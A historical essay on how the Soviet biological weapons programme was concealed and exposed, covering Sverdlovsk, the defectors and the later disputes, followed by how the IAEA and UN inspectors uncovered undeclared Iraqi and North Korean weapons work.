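Alibek's recruitment shows how concealment worked at the lowest level. In April 1975 a man came to his medical institute in Siberia and interviewed him for less than ten minutes. The man said the job had "something to do with biological defense" and told him not to mention the conversation even to his parents. Alibek's orders assigned him to a post office box. He had expected to live in Moscow, but the box belonged to a plant in the town of Omutninsk. He later carried two identity papers, one as a civilian employee of Biopreparat and the other showing his military rank.

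Secrecy also limited what senior people knew. Access to the programme required a special clearance, known as F, which very few officials held when the expansion began. The government classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was about to become illegal. Biopreparat's managers could know a great deal about the research without knowing why the leadership wanted it. Alibek could see information about the whole programme, but when he met military planners in 1988 to discuss arming missiles with disease agents, they did not tell him which cities they had chosen as targets, and he did not ask. He heard some of the names at later meetings.

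The barriers also worked within the armed forces. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former high-level Soviet planners about military strategy. Zilinskas searched the two resulting volumes and found neither "biology" nor "biological" in them.

### Capacity in reserve

Hiding a stockpile is risky because an inspector who finds it needs no further proof. The Soviet Union kept stocks, but much of its biological weapons capability lay in at least seven or eight reserve plants that could make ordinary microbiological products in peacetime. Leitenberg estimates that, within a year of a government order to prepare for a major war, the plants together could begin producing weapons agents in thousand-ton quantities.

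Soviet leaders seem to have understood the advantage of not holding stocks. According to Politburo papers, officials proposed in November 1986 to destroy the stocks and keep the rest of the programme, which would have removed the clearest evidence of a violation and left most of the capability. The reserve plants also made timely detection much harder for outsiders, because the obvious signs would have appeared only after the order to switch to weapons production. Other countries would then have had at most a year to notice and respond.

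### Silence and isolation

State censors reviewed everything published or broadcast in the Soviet Union, and some worked inside the Academy of Sciences, the Ministry of Defence and the KGB, the security service. Many weapons scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. The KGB guarded the weapons sites and spied on their staff.

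The researchers behind the insulin experiment in San Francisco wanted credit for it, so they published, and this eventually exposed part of the truth. The Soviet state could reward its scientists without publication, through good pay, promotion, awards, holidays and access to special shops. A scientist who objected had no independent newspaper to approach and could not safely resign.

Soviet journals published hardly any research labelled as biological defence, even though the Convention permitted such research and publishing it would have made the cover story more convincing. But published work would also have given foreign scientists something to compare with what the institutes were actually doing.

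Under these controls, the programme ran for 16 years, from 1973 to 1989, before its first known defector reached the West. If it employed 30,000 people on average, about half its peak, they worked some 480,000 person-years in that time. That is weaker evidence of their loyalty than it seems, because most of them did not know what their work was for.

### Why each site looked defensible

Factories that make vaccines, medicines, cheese and beer use large tanks for growing microbes, and laboratories that study dangerous diseases need sealed rooms and guards. Smithson points out that biological weapons plants have few distinctive features that satellites can see, and that they are scarcely easier to recognise from inside. Because the same equipment had civilian uses, each Soviet site had a plausible defence when anyone looked at it alone.

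A rough calculation shows how much the legend of defence helped to hide the weapons work. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a site is making weapons. The site has armed guards, sealed laboratories, spare production capacity and military funding, and each feature is twice as common at weapons sites as at innocent ones. If the four features are independent, the chance rises to about 46%. But a secret vaccine programme for the army would explain all four. If the analyst therefore has to count them as one piece of evidence, the chance rises only to about 10%.

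A government could more easily explain one vaccine plant with too much capacity than a whole network of them under an army directorate. Because the work was compartmentalized, most insiders could not see the whole network, and without inspections, outsiders could not piece it together.

### Why the government did it

The people who made the decision never explained it publicly. Zilinskas suggests the General Staff saw the United States as the stronger nuclear power and worried about war with China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Biological weapons might weaken whoever survived a nuclear war or offset China's advantage in numbers. Many of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed believed China was the target.

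The American part of this argument is doubtful. Leitenberg notes that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which left Europe and China as the likely targets. Money and ambition may have mattered as much as strategy. Biopreparat's director thought biological weapons were very cheap compared with other weapons, the generals wanted any technology the Americans might have, and the biologists wanted laboratories.

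Soviet officials also accused the United States of cheating, and the KGB told every weapons scientist the same at mandatory briefings. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research institutes, and complained that the visit was superficial. Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that Moscow did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up such weapons, and regarded the treaty as a "worthless piece of paper".

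In the Soviet account, the United States had closed its government laboratories but moved the work to universities and companies. Visits to the closed laboratories could not disprove this. Harold Brown had reasoned similarly in 1961, when he assumed that the Soviet Union might be testing nuclear weapons in secret because nobody could show otherwise. But the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the American programme had ended. Zilinskas thinks they had seen reports of this, and that military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. The claim of American cheating may have been more their way of justifying the Soviet programme than their actual reason for supporting it.

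### The false American programme

The United States had given the Soviet Union some grounds for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. One channel was Cassidy, an army sergeant whom the FBI had steered towards a Soviet naval attaché in 1959, according to a summary of David Wise's book *Cassidy's Run* in Lobster's *Cold War Stories*.

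The deception became much more dangerous after Nixon's announcement. The Americans now used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been too clever.

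Historians differ over how much damage the operation did. The messages arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, while Soviet leaders were deciding to expand their biological weapons program. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, quotes them calling the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing belief. Two years later Leitenberg concluded more firmly that it had not affected the decision. He had interviewed former officials and senior scientists, and found no mention of the operation in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

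Those papers are weak evidence, because they date from at least 15 years after the decision, and by 1989 both Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were dead. But the other motives were strong enough to drive the programme without the deception. Soviet intelligence never found the American programme it had heard about, and the expansion continued for years after the messages stopped. The deception probably made the KGB's story easier to believe but did not create the programme. It also undermined an honest American renunciation when the United States most needed the Soviet Union to believe it.

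### What the secrecy cost

Zilinskas notes that once the Soviet Union signed the Convention, its biological weapons could no longer deter an attack, because it could not admit to having them. It could still surprise an enemy in war, but it ran the political risk of exposure for as long as the programme existed.

Secrecy may also have slowed the science. *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that the working conditions needed to avoid detection conflict with producing knowledge, and its chapter on the Soviet programme is titled "Failed Integration". Scientists who could not discuss their work with the laboratory next door lost a normal way of solving problems. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems, but its stocks still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. Genetic research had justified the programme's expansion more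 than 15 years earlier.

Problems besides secrecy held the programme back. Soviet biology had to recover from the damage done by Lysenko, many laboratories lacked advanced equipment, and Smithson writes that funding cuts in 1991 stopped work before the newest agents went into production. Even so, Western scientists who later visited Biopreparat were impressed by what its researchers had achieved. Keeping the work in separate compartments probably delayed the programme, but nobody can say by how much.

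### The military side

Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from former Biopreparat staff who defected, gave interviews or wrote memoirs. According to Zilinskas, no one from the Ministry of Defence has spoken truthfully about the military part, which he calls larger and more important than Biopreparat. Alibek, however, said that Biopreparat had more than half the staff.

They also do not know how the General Staff planned to use the weapons, or against whom. Former weapons scientists could offer only guesses picked up from military colleagues. The Soviet papers on the decision remain secret, and Russian law makes it a crime to reveal information about the old programme. In 2016 the military's three main biological institutes were still closed to outsiders, so nobody outside Russia could establish what their staff had achieved or whether the weapons work there had ended.

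## How the Soviet biological programme was exposed, and what followed

The treaty gave outsiders no right to enter Soviet laboratories, so in the 1970s Western governments had to judge them from satellite images, intercepted messages and rumours. American analysts had long suspected that a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, did research on biological weapons, but they knew little more. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history the Federation of American Scientists summarises, call American intelligence on the programme in those years "meager and often of dubious value".

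Violations were very hard to identify because research on disease is dual use, as the Defense Intelligence Agency conceded in 1986. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, analysts completely missed that the Soviet Union was producing material for weapons until an accident revealed it.

### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

On Monday 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from the suspected site, known as Compound 19. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, blame maintenance staff who failed to replace a vent filter, an account that came from people in the weapons programme. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals that people usually catch through the skin, and more rarely by eating contaminated meat or inhaling spores. It does not spread from person to person.

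The first victims fell ill on 4 April. Dawn reported that the military did not warn the civilian authorities, and that hospital officials learned only that they should expect some kind of infectious disease. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April. New cases appeared until mid-May. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) later identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

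Doctors in the city offered vaccination to 59,000 people, and about four-fifths accepted. Police shot stray dogs, and officials at road checkpoints burned meat that had not passed inspection. Posters warned people not to eat such meat. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which makes more sense against something that had settled from the air than against contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated the medical records.

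### The first reports

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, close to Soviet émigrés, briefly reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. CIA analysts noted that Sverdlovsk had a suspect installation, but saw too little evidence to blame the deaths on illegal weapons stocks. Early in 1980 the newspaper reported an explosion near the city and about a thousand deaths. The analysts then looked again at satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and evidence that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

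The rumours were right about the place, the month and the disease, but wrong about the explosion, and they overstated the deaths about fifteenfold. By March 1980 most American agencies saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. They argued in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* that the number of victims implied more infectious material than peaceful work could need. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks had played a part but saw too little evidence of current production.

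On 17 March 1980 the American embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet government to explain an outbreak of anthrax. The Foreign Ministry answered three days later, in a statement printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980). The ministry confirmed an "ordinary outbreak" among animals and said that people had caught intestinal anthrax from meat sold without veterinary checks. Governments were meeting in Geneva that month to review the treaty, and the ministry accused Washington of trying to cast a shadow on it.

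The American side had handled the matter clumsily. A State Department spokesman announced "disturbing indications" of a violation that week, and Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* called the affair an example of the Carter administration's overreactions and conflicting signals. The Soviet official who delivered the reply complained that the ambassador's private remarks had reached the press within a day. Beecher's *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (1980) reported that the administration dismissed the meat story and hoped to present its evidence to senior Soviet biologists. The Soviet government kept independent investigators out of Sverdlovsk for another twelve years.

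### Why some scientists believed the meat story

Parts of the official Soviet account were true. Anthrax had occurred among animals in the region since before 1917, and livestock south of the city did die of it in April 1979. American analysts believed that inhaled anthrax killed quickly, but people went on dying for nearly two months, which weakened the American case. The analysts therefore supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle, so both governments blamed meat for some of the deaths.

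The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He noticed that the intelligence reports contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, although the Soviet story depended on intestinal cases. Meselson took this as a reason to distrust the informants, who had mostly passed on second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, rather than the Soviet story. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had seen nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that spores could have escaped from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

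Meselson had been asking to visit the Soviet Union. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) describes how he renewed the request that June through the head of the Pugwash Conferences, a forum for scientists from both blocs, and then met four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. American officials who heard his account thought he had not pressed the "tough questions". In 1988 two of the physicians came to the United States and presented 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Sixty-four patients had died, all of them intestinal cases. Meselson called the physicians' explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking to investigate in Sverdlovsk itself.

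CIA analysts still rejected the Soviet account, and in May 1988 they wrote a secret critique of it. They disputed, among other things, its claim that more men than women had died because the head of the household got the largest portion of meat. The analysts were right to reject the account, but they could not publish their best evidence, while the Soviet physicians could present case numbers and autopsy data to anyone who came to hear them.

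### The victims and the wind

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. One was a list of 68 dead that officials had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The researchers checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. The preserved tissue showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

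The team then worked out where 66 of the victims had been in the daytime during the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and another three lived in it. Nine victims had neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city, but five of them were reservists who had attended classes at an army base inside the strip. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so they must have inhaled the spores during the day, and no earlier than that Monday.

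Investigators used weather records to date the release to 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and did not do so again before the first people fell ill. In the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed wind from that direction. Anthrax also killed animals in six villages along the same line to the south, the farthest of them 50 kilometres away.

Bad meat might have caused a cluster of cases around a market, but it would not have caused cases along the path of the wind or disproportionately affected reservists on a course. A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have done the most harm near the compound. The team replied that a cloud widens as it travels, so it reaches more people even as it thins.

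Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. It proved that the spores came from the compound, but not what the staff had been doing there. The team estimated that the escape could have been small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American weapons specialists thought the estimate absurdly low, and Alibek, Biopreparat's former second in command, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Miller's *Anthrax mystery* reports that a later study of DNA from two victims found an ordinary strain like those used for vaccines. This is only weak evidence against weapons work, because none of the agents in Soviet stocks had been genetically modified.

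The accident closed the production plant but not the programme. The military built up a replacement at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

### Yellow rain

During the dispute over Sverdlovsk, the United States made a second accusation, which was probably false. Refugees from Laos said that aircraft had released a yellow substance over villages and that people then fell ill and died. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced evidence that the substance contained fungal toxins. A CIA estimate of February 1982 concluded that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins and helped Lao and Vietnamese forces use them, and that thousands of people had died since 1976.

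The government had refugees' testimony, reports of Soviet chemical attacks in Afghanistan, and laboratory results that seemed to show toxins. Its analysts judged that no other explanation fitted all the evidence. But later tests of many more samples failed to confirm the toxins, and scientists who examined the yellow spots found they were mostly pollen. Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms and can release droppings in a shower. Many scientists came to agree.

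Evidence from the Soviet side supports the same conclusion. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the programme had not produced these toxins, according to slides on their book from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The bees do not explain the refugees' illnesses, though people fleeing a war had many other reasons to fall ill.

American officials did not give up the toxin charge easily. A secret report held by the Reagan Library lists the possible end of the alleged attacks in 1982 or 1983 as a rare case in which exposure might have stopped a violation. In 1984 the Reagan administration formally found that the Soviet Union kept an offensive biological weapons programme and had also helped to produce and use toxins. Ford (2020) quotes this finding in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* without correcting it. The finding was right about the weapons programme and probably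 wrong about the toxins, but both claims came from the same agencies and rested on evidence that outsiders could not inspect. Wampler and Blanton think the weakness of the toxin charge probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk.

### Pasechnik and the private protest

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first insider to reach the West, defecting to Britain in October 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. The agencies had underestimated it despite watching for the decade since Sverdlovsk and accusing the Soviet Union of cheating for most of that time.

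The Soviet Union had still not finished carrying out its 1986 plan to destroy the stocks but keep the rest of the programme. It had made the plan because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty raised the prospect of foreign inspectors at Soviet sites. The Politburo had allowed 18 months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat won extensions into 1990.

On 15 May 1990 the American and British governments protested privately and proposed to settle the matter quietly. Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a three-page memorandum describing the programme, though it contained some false information and claimed that the Americans were running one too. The officials who ran the Soviet programme wrote the formal reply. Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

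Gorbachev first told Western leaders that he would find out about the biological programme. He later told them that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons and that he had heard the Americans did. Zaikov's memorandum makes it hard to believe that Gorbachev didn't know about the programme, though the KGB and the generals controlled much of the information he received.

### The visits of 1991

Gorbachev agreed to visits, and in January 1991 American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat institutes. The staff had months to prepare. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later wrote that his hosts at Obolensk, near Moscow, cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of some laboratories and argued over access to a test chamber. At Koltsovo in Siberia, an employee mentioned work on smallpox, but senior staff denied it. The tour did not include the Defence Ministry's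 own institutes. The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, though their hosts admitted nothing.

The Soviet side wanted equal access. Britain had opposed this, but in December 1991 a Soviet delegation toured American sites. Alibek, a member of the delegation, writes that the tour convinced him the United States had no weapons programme. He left for America in 1992.

Alibek's testimony mattered because he had overseen dozens of sites, while Pasechnik had run one. His testimony showed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the programme. According to CISSM, his debriefings did not include his later claim about long-range missiles armed with disease agents.

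### Yeltsin's admission and the three-way process

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. At the end of 1991 the United States gave his foreign minister a CIA summary of the programme. In February 1992 Yeltsin told President George Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," he told a Russian newspaper that spring. He said he had kept silent earlier because nobody had asked him.

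On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin banned the work by decree. An Izvestiya headline listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* said "we were deceived". But Yeltsin left the old managers in place. He promised to dismiss the head of Biopreparat and a senior Defence Ministry general, who had both advised him to continue the programme, but he did not do so.

Later that year another scientist from Pasechnik's institute defected, and the United States and Britain pressed for a meeting. In September 1992 they signed a statement with Russia in Moscow. Russia admitted the Soviet violation, said that experimental production had continued until March 1992, and promised access to its military sites.

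Visits to non-military sites went ahead until 1994 and confirmed what the Western governments believed. The statement also gave Russia the right to visit American and British sites, and the Russian military used this to stall. From late 1993 its negotiators demanded agreed definitions and procedures before anyone could enter a military site. They also asked to see American military medical laboratories overseas. The military made Russian diplomats withdraw concessions they had offered. By 1996 Yeltsin had told President Bill Clinton not to raise the matter again, and the process ended without a visit to the main military institutes.

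Equal access was a reasonable principle, and the United States had secrets of its own to protect. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, it rejected a draft agreement that would have added a system of inspections to the treaty. American officials argued that the system would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Russia's obstruction supports the first argument, but the rejection left the treaty with no inspections.

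### What the United States alleges now

American assessments of Russia have changed several times since then. In 2005 the State Department judged that Russia still had an offensive programme. In 2010 it saw no sign that Russian research had a forbidden purpose, and in 2020 it said only that it could not conclude Russia had disposed of what it inherited. The State Department (2025) again asserted that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program", and that it had absorbed the Soviet programme rather than dismantling it.

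The published evidence only partly supports the charge. The department points to incomplete declarations, closed military institutes and expensive renovations at one of them, in Sergiyev Posad. These fit a hidden weapons programme, but they also fit a secretive army modernising its defences against disease. The department also states that Russia has never revealed its military sites in its annual declarations. According to an American cable (State Department, 1988), the Soviet Union did name some of them in October 1987, including those at Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad), and described them as centres for biological defence. American officials may have stronger secret evidence, as they did in the 1980s, when they were right about the programme but probably wrong about the toxins.

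In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Defence Ministry rejected the military explanation for Sverdlovsk, arguing that nobody fell ill on the base. But the government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived there, in Compound 19. By 2012 Russia had returned to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

Russia also makes accusations. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry said newly declassified American documents supported its claim of military research at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The ministry cited a map of laboratories that studied diseases such as plague and anthrax. Public health laboratories study these diseases too, so the map does not show that the laboratories worked on weapons. A month earlier Russia had accused Germany of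 running a military programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* warns that, without verification, the treaty is becoming a forum for such accusations.

A more recent case resembles 1979 in that foreign governments have to rely on what Moscow chooses to tell them. In October 2026 the United States warned Russia that its silence about the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia ran counter to its health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) notes that Russian officials had given conflicting accounts. According to Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026), the State Department formally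 asked for more information. The death is not in itself evidence of weapons work, since such centres protect people from a real disease.

### From breach to consequence

The Soviet Union had approved the expansion by 1973, so it was in breach from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975.

| Event | Date | Years since the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| First press report of a germ accident | October 1979 | 4.6 |
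| American request for an explanation | March 1980 | 5.0 |
| Formal American finding of a violation | January 1984 | 8.8 |
| Pasechnik's defection | October 1989 | 14.6 |
| Private American and British protest | May 1990 | 15.1 |
| First site visits | January 1991 | 15.8 |
| Yeltsin's decree | April 1992 | 17.0 |
| Publication of the wind study | November 1994 | 19.6 |

It thus took about five years for suspicion to arise and nearly fifteen for an insider to provide proof. Detection came too late, because by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested its newer agents and had them ready.

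The proof drew so little response partly because Western governments kept it private. In 1990 Gorbachev was withdrawing from Eastern Europe, accepting a united Germany and cutting his tank forces, while hardliners at home grew stronger. Washington and London did not want to weaken him, and later they were just as careful with Yeltsin. The choice was defensible because Gorbachev's other concessions mattered more to them than a quick end to the biological programme. But it spared the Soviet government public embarrassment and left the generals free to stall.

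The two governments also attached no serious penalty to the violation. American officials had complained about Soviet violations for years with little effect, and in December 1987 President Reagan acknowledged that the Soviet Union had not corrected them (Reagan Library, 1987). Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar after the United States warned that it would conclude no new treaty on strategic weapons until he did. The United States set no such condition for biological weapons, and the two presidents signed the strategic arms treaty in July 1991 while the programme was still running. A would-be violator of the kind Iklé describes, who fears the reaction to discovery rather than discovery itself, would have had little reason to be deterred.

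The radar was also easier to deal with because its dismantling was visible by satellite, whereas an order to stop secret research had to be carried out by the officials who had run the research. Even Yeltsin complained that his deputies could not find out what was happening.

Poverty and the break-up of the Soviet Union damaged the programme more than the protests had. More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after 1991. Stepnogorsk was now in independent Kazakhstan, which let an American team visit it in 1995. Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, but only about ten to twelve are known to have gone to Iran, none from the four main Biopreparat institutes. The military institutes stayed in Russia, under the ministry that had refused to open them.

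## How undeclared nuclear sites were found, from Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2009

Unlike the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provided for inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Throughout the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs.

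### Safeguards before 1991

The agency's checks, called safeguards, worked like an audit. A government declared its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors measured the material, compared it with the records, and left seals and cameras to show whether anyone moved it between visits. For each plant they calculated:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of material that seems to be missing is rarely zero, even at an honest plant, because no measurement is exact. The agency treated 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 5 kilograms. If inspectors accept false alarms 5% of the time, they can raise an alarm only when more than about 8.2 kilograms seem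 to be missing. A theft of 8 kilograms would then set off the alarm slightly less than half the time, which is one reason the agency also used seals and cameras.

Before 1991, IAEA safeguards did not help against material that a government never declared. Hans Blix, who headed the agency from 1981 to 1997, recalled in Onderco's *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (2016) that inspectors went only to declared places, and only to agreed "strategic points" within them. He had asked for stronger powers, but member states did not like having inspectors in sensitive plants. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere but had never done so, and no government had asked it to look further in Iraq. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

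### What Iraq hid

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the attack had led them to start a secret enrichment programme. Davis and Kay, two members of the inspection teams, estimated in their 1992 article *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion over a decade. They wrote that Iraq's real intentions for Osirak remained unknown, and they did not accept that it had been innocent before the bombing.

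Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used large magnets. The United States had used it during the Second World War and then given it up for more efficient methods, and Western experts did not expect anyone to return to it. Laboratories could buy the equipment freely. Iraq turned down another method partly because it feared the purchases would attract attention. Davis and Kay say that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all made a major error in failing to consider the magnets. They leave open whether the sheer quantity of ordinary equipment Iraq bought should have aroused suspicion.

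Iraq built a plant for full-scale production at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, and began a copy at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of fences to mark it as important, though the area around it was closed to civilians. Iraq also secretly made about 3 grams of plutonium at a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. That was less than a two-thousandth of the 8 kilograms that safeguards were designed to detect.

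### The war, the defector and the trucks

The first clue to Tarmiya's importance came by accident during the 1991 Gulf War. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. Analysts still thought the building might be a missile factory or a centrifuge plant (centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas), and bombers destroyed it.

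The cease-fire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare all its banned weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that on 18 April Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later Iraq listed some nuclear material and sites but, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), left out the enrichment plants and the places where it was developing a bomb.

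The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. At Tarmiya they found an enormous electricity supply and halls for chemical processing, which did not fit a missile factory or centrifuges. While they were in Iraq, an electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge project based on magnets, which explained the buildings.

In June, observers saw Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large metal discs. Inspectors followed the equipment to a military site at Abu Ghraib on 23 June, but guards kept them out for three days, and the site was empty when they got in. The Iraqis had always had at least six hours' notice of inspections, but on 28 June the team turned up unannounced at a transport compound in Falluja. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the desert. Inspectors drove 30 kilometres around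 the compound and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men fired on them and searched them, but they kept the film. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme, and on 18 July the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its agreement.

Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, which may be too short. Tarmiya's main hall was meant to hold 70 separating machines, which at full performance could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Only eight were working when the war began, and Iraq had been installing about one a month. At that pace the hall would have taken almost six years to fill, although another 17 machines were already in assembly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* also says large output was expected in the mid-1990s.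 On either estimate, other countries found the programme in time only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

Another team, the United Nations Special Commission, looked for biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Until 1995 Iraq said its biological work had consisted of ten people doing basic research. The commission found the flaw in this account by applying the IAEA's accounting methods to growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria.

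In April 1995 the inspectors reported to the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth media in 1988. They could find only 22 tonnes of it. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted them almost two centuries, but the manufacturers guaranteed the media for only four or five years. Hospitals buy media in packages of a kilogram or less, because an opened package soon spoils, but Iraq's imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

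Iraq said that an official had ordered too much growth medium by mistake and that the missing 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals, where rioters destroyed them after the war. But hospitals in regions without riots had received none, and nobody had sent replacements to the looted hospitals. Iraq produced delivery papers, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. Other governments gave the UN commission the records of Iraq's foreign suppliers, which Iraq could not alter.

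On 20 June the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reported the commission's conclusion that Iraq had probably used at least some of the purchases to make biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced agents for weapons, but denied putting them into any. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later, knowing that he would talk, Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to a second United Nations note that October. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding the information. The missing media had thus exposed the programme before Kamel defected, but Iraq admitted to the weapons only afterwards.

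Aita (1995), in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions*, reported that Iraq's first admission apparently led the Security Council to put off any thought of lifting the oil embargo. The council had good reason to distrust Iraq, but a government that is hiding something will notice when admitting it leads to worse treatment than staying silent.

### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and waste and wiped surfaces in the laboratory, and chemical tests contradicted the declaration.

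Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into the element americium in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 13% after three. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows roughly when somebody separated the plutonium. The North Korean samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same batch, so there had to be more plutonium somewhere. The samples could not show whether it was grams or kilograms.

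To find out, the IAEA needed to see two places that appeared to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of them, and Blix requested a special inspection. North Korea refused. In March it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor and separation plant in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The agreement put off inspection of the waste sites for years, and it collapsed in 2002–03 before any inspector had seen them. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

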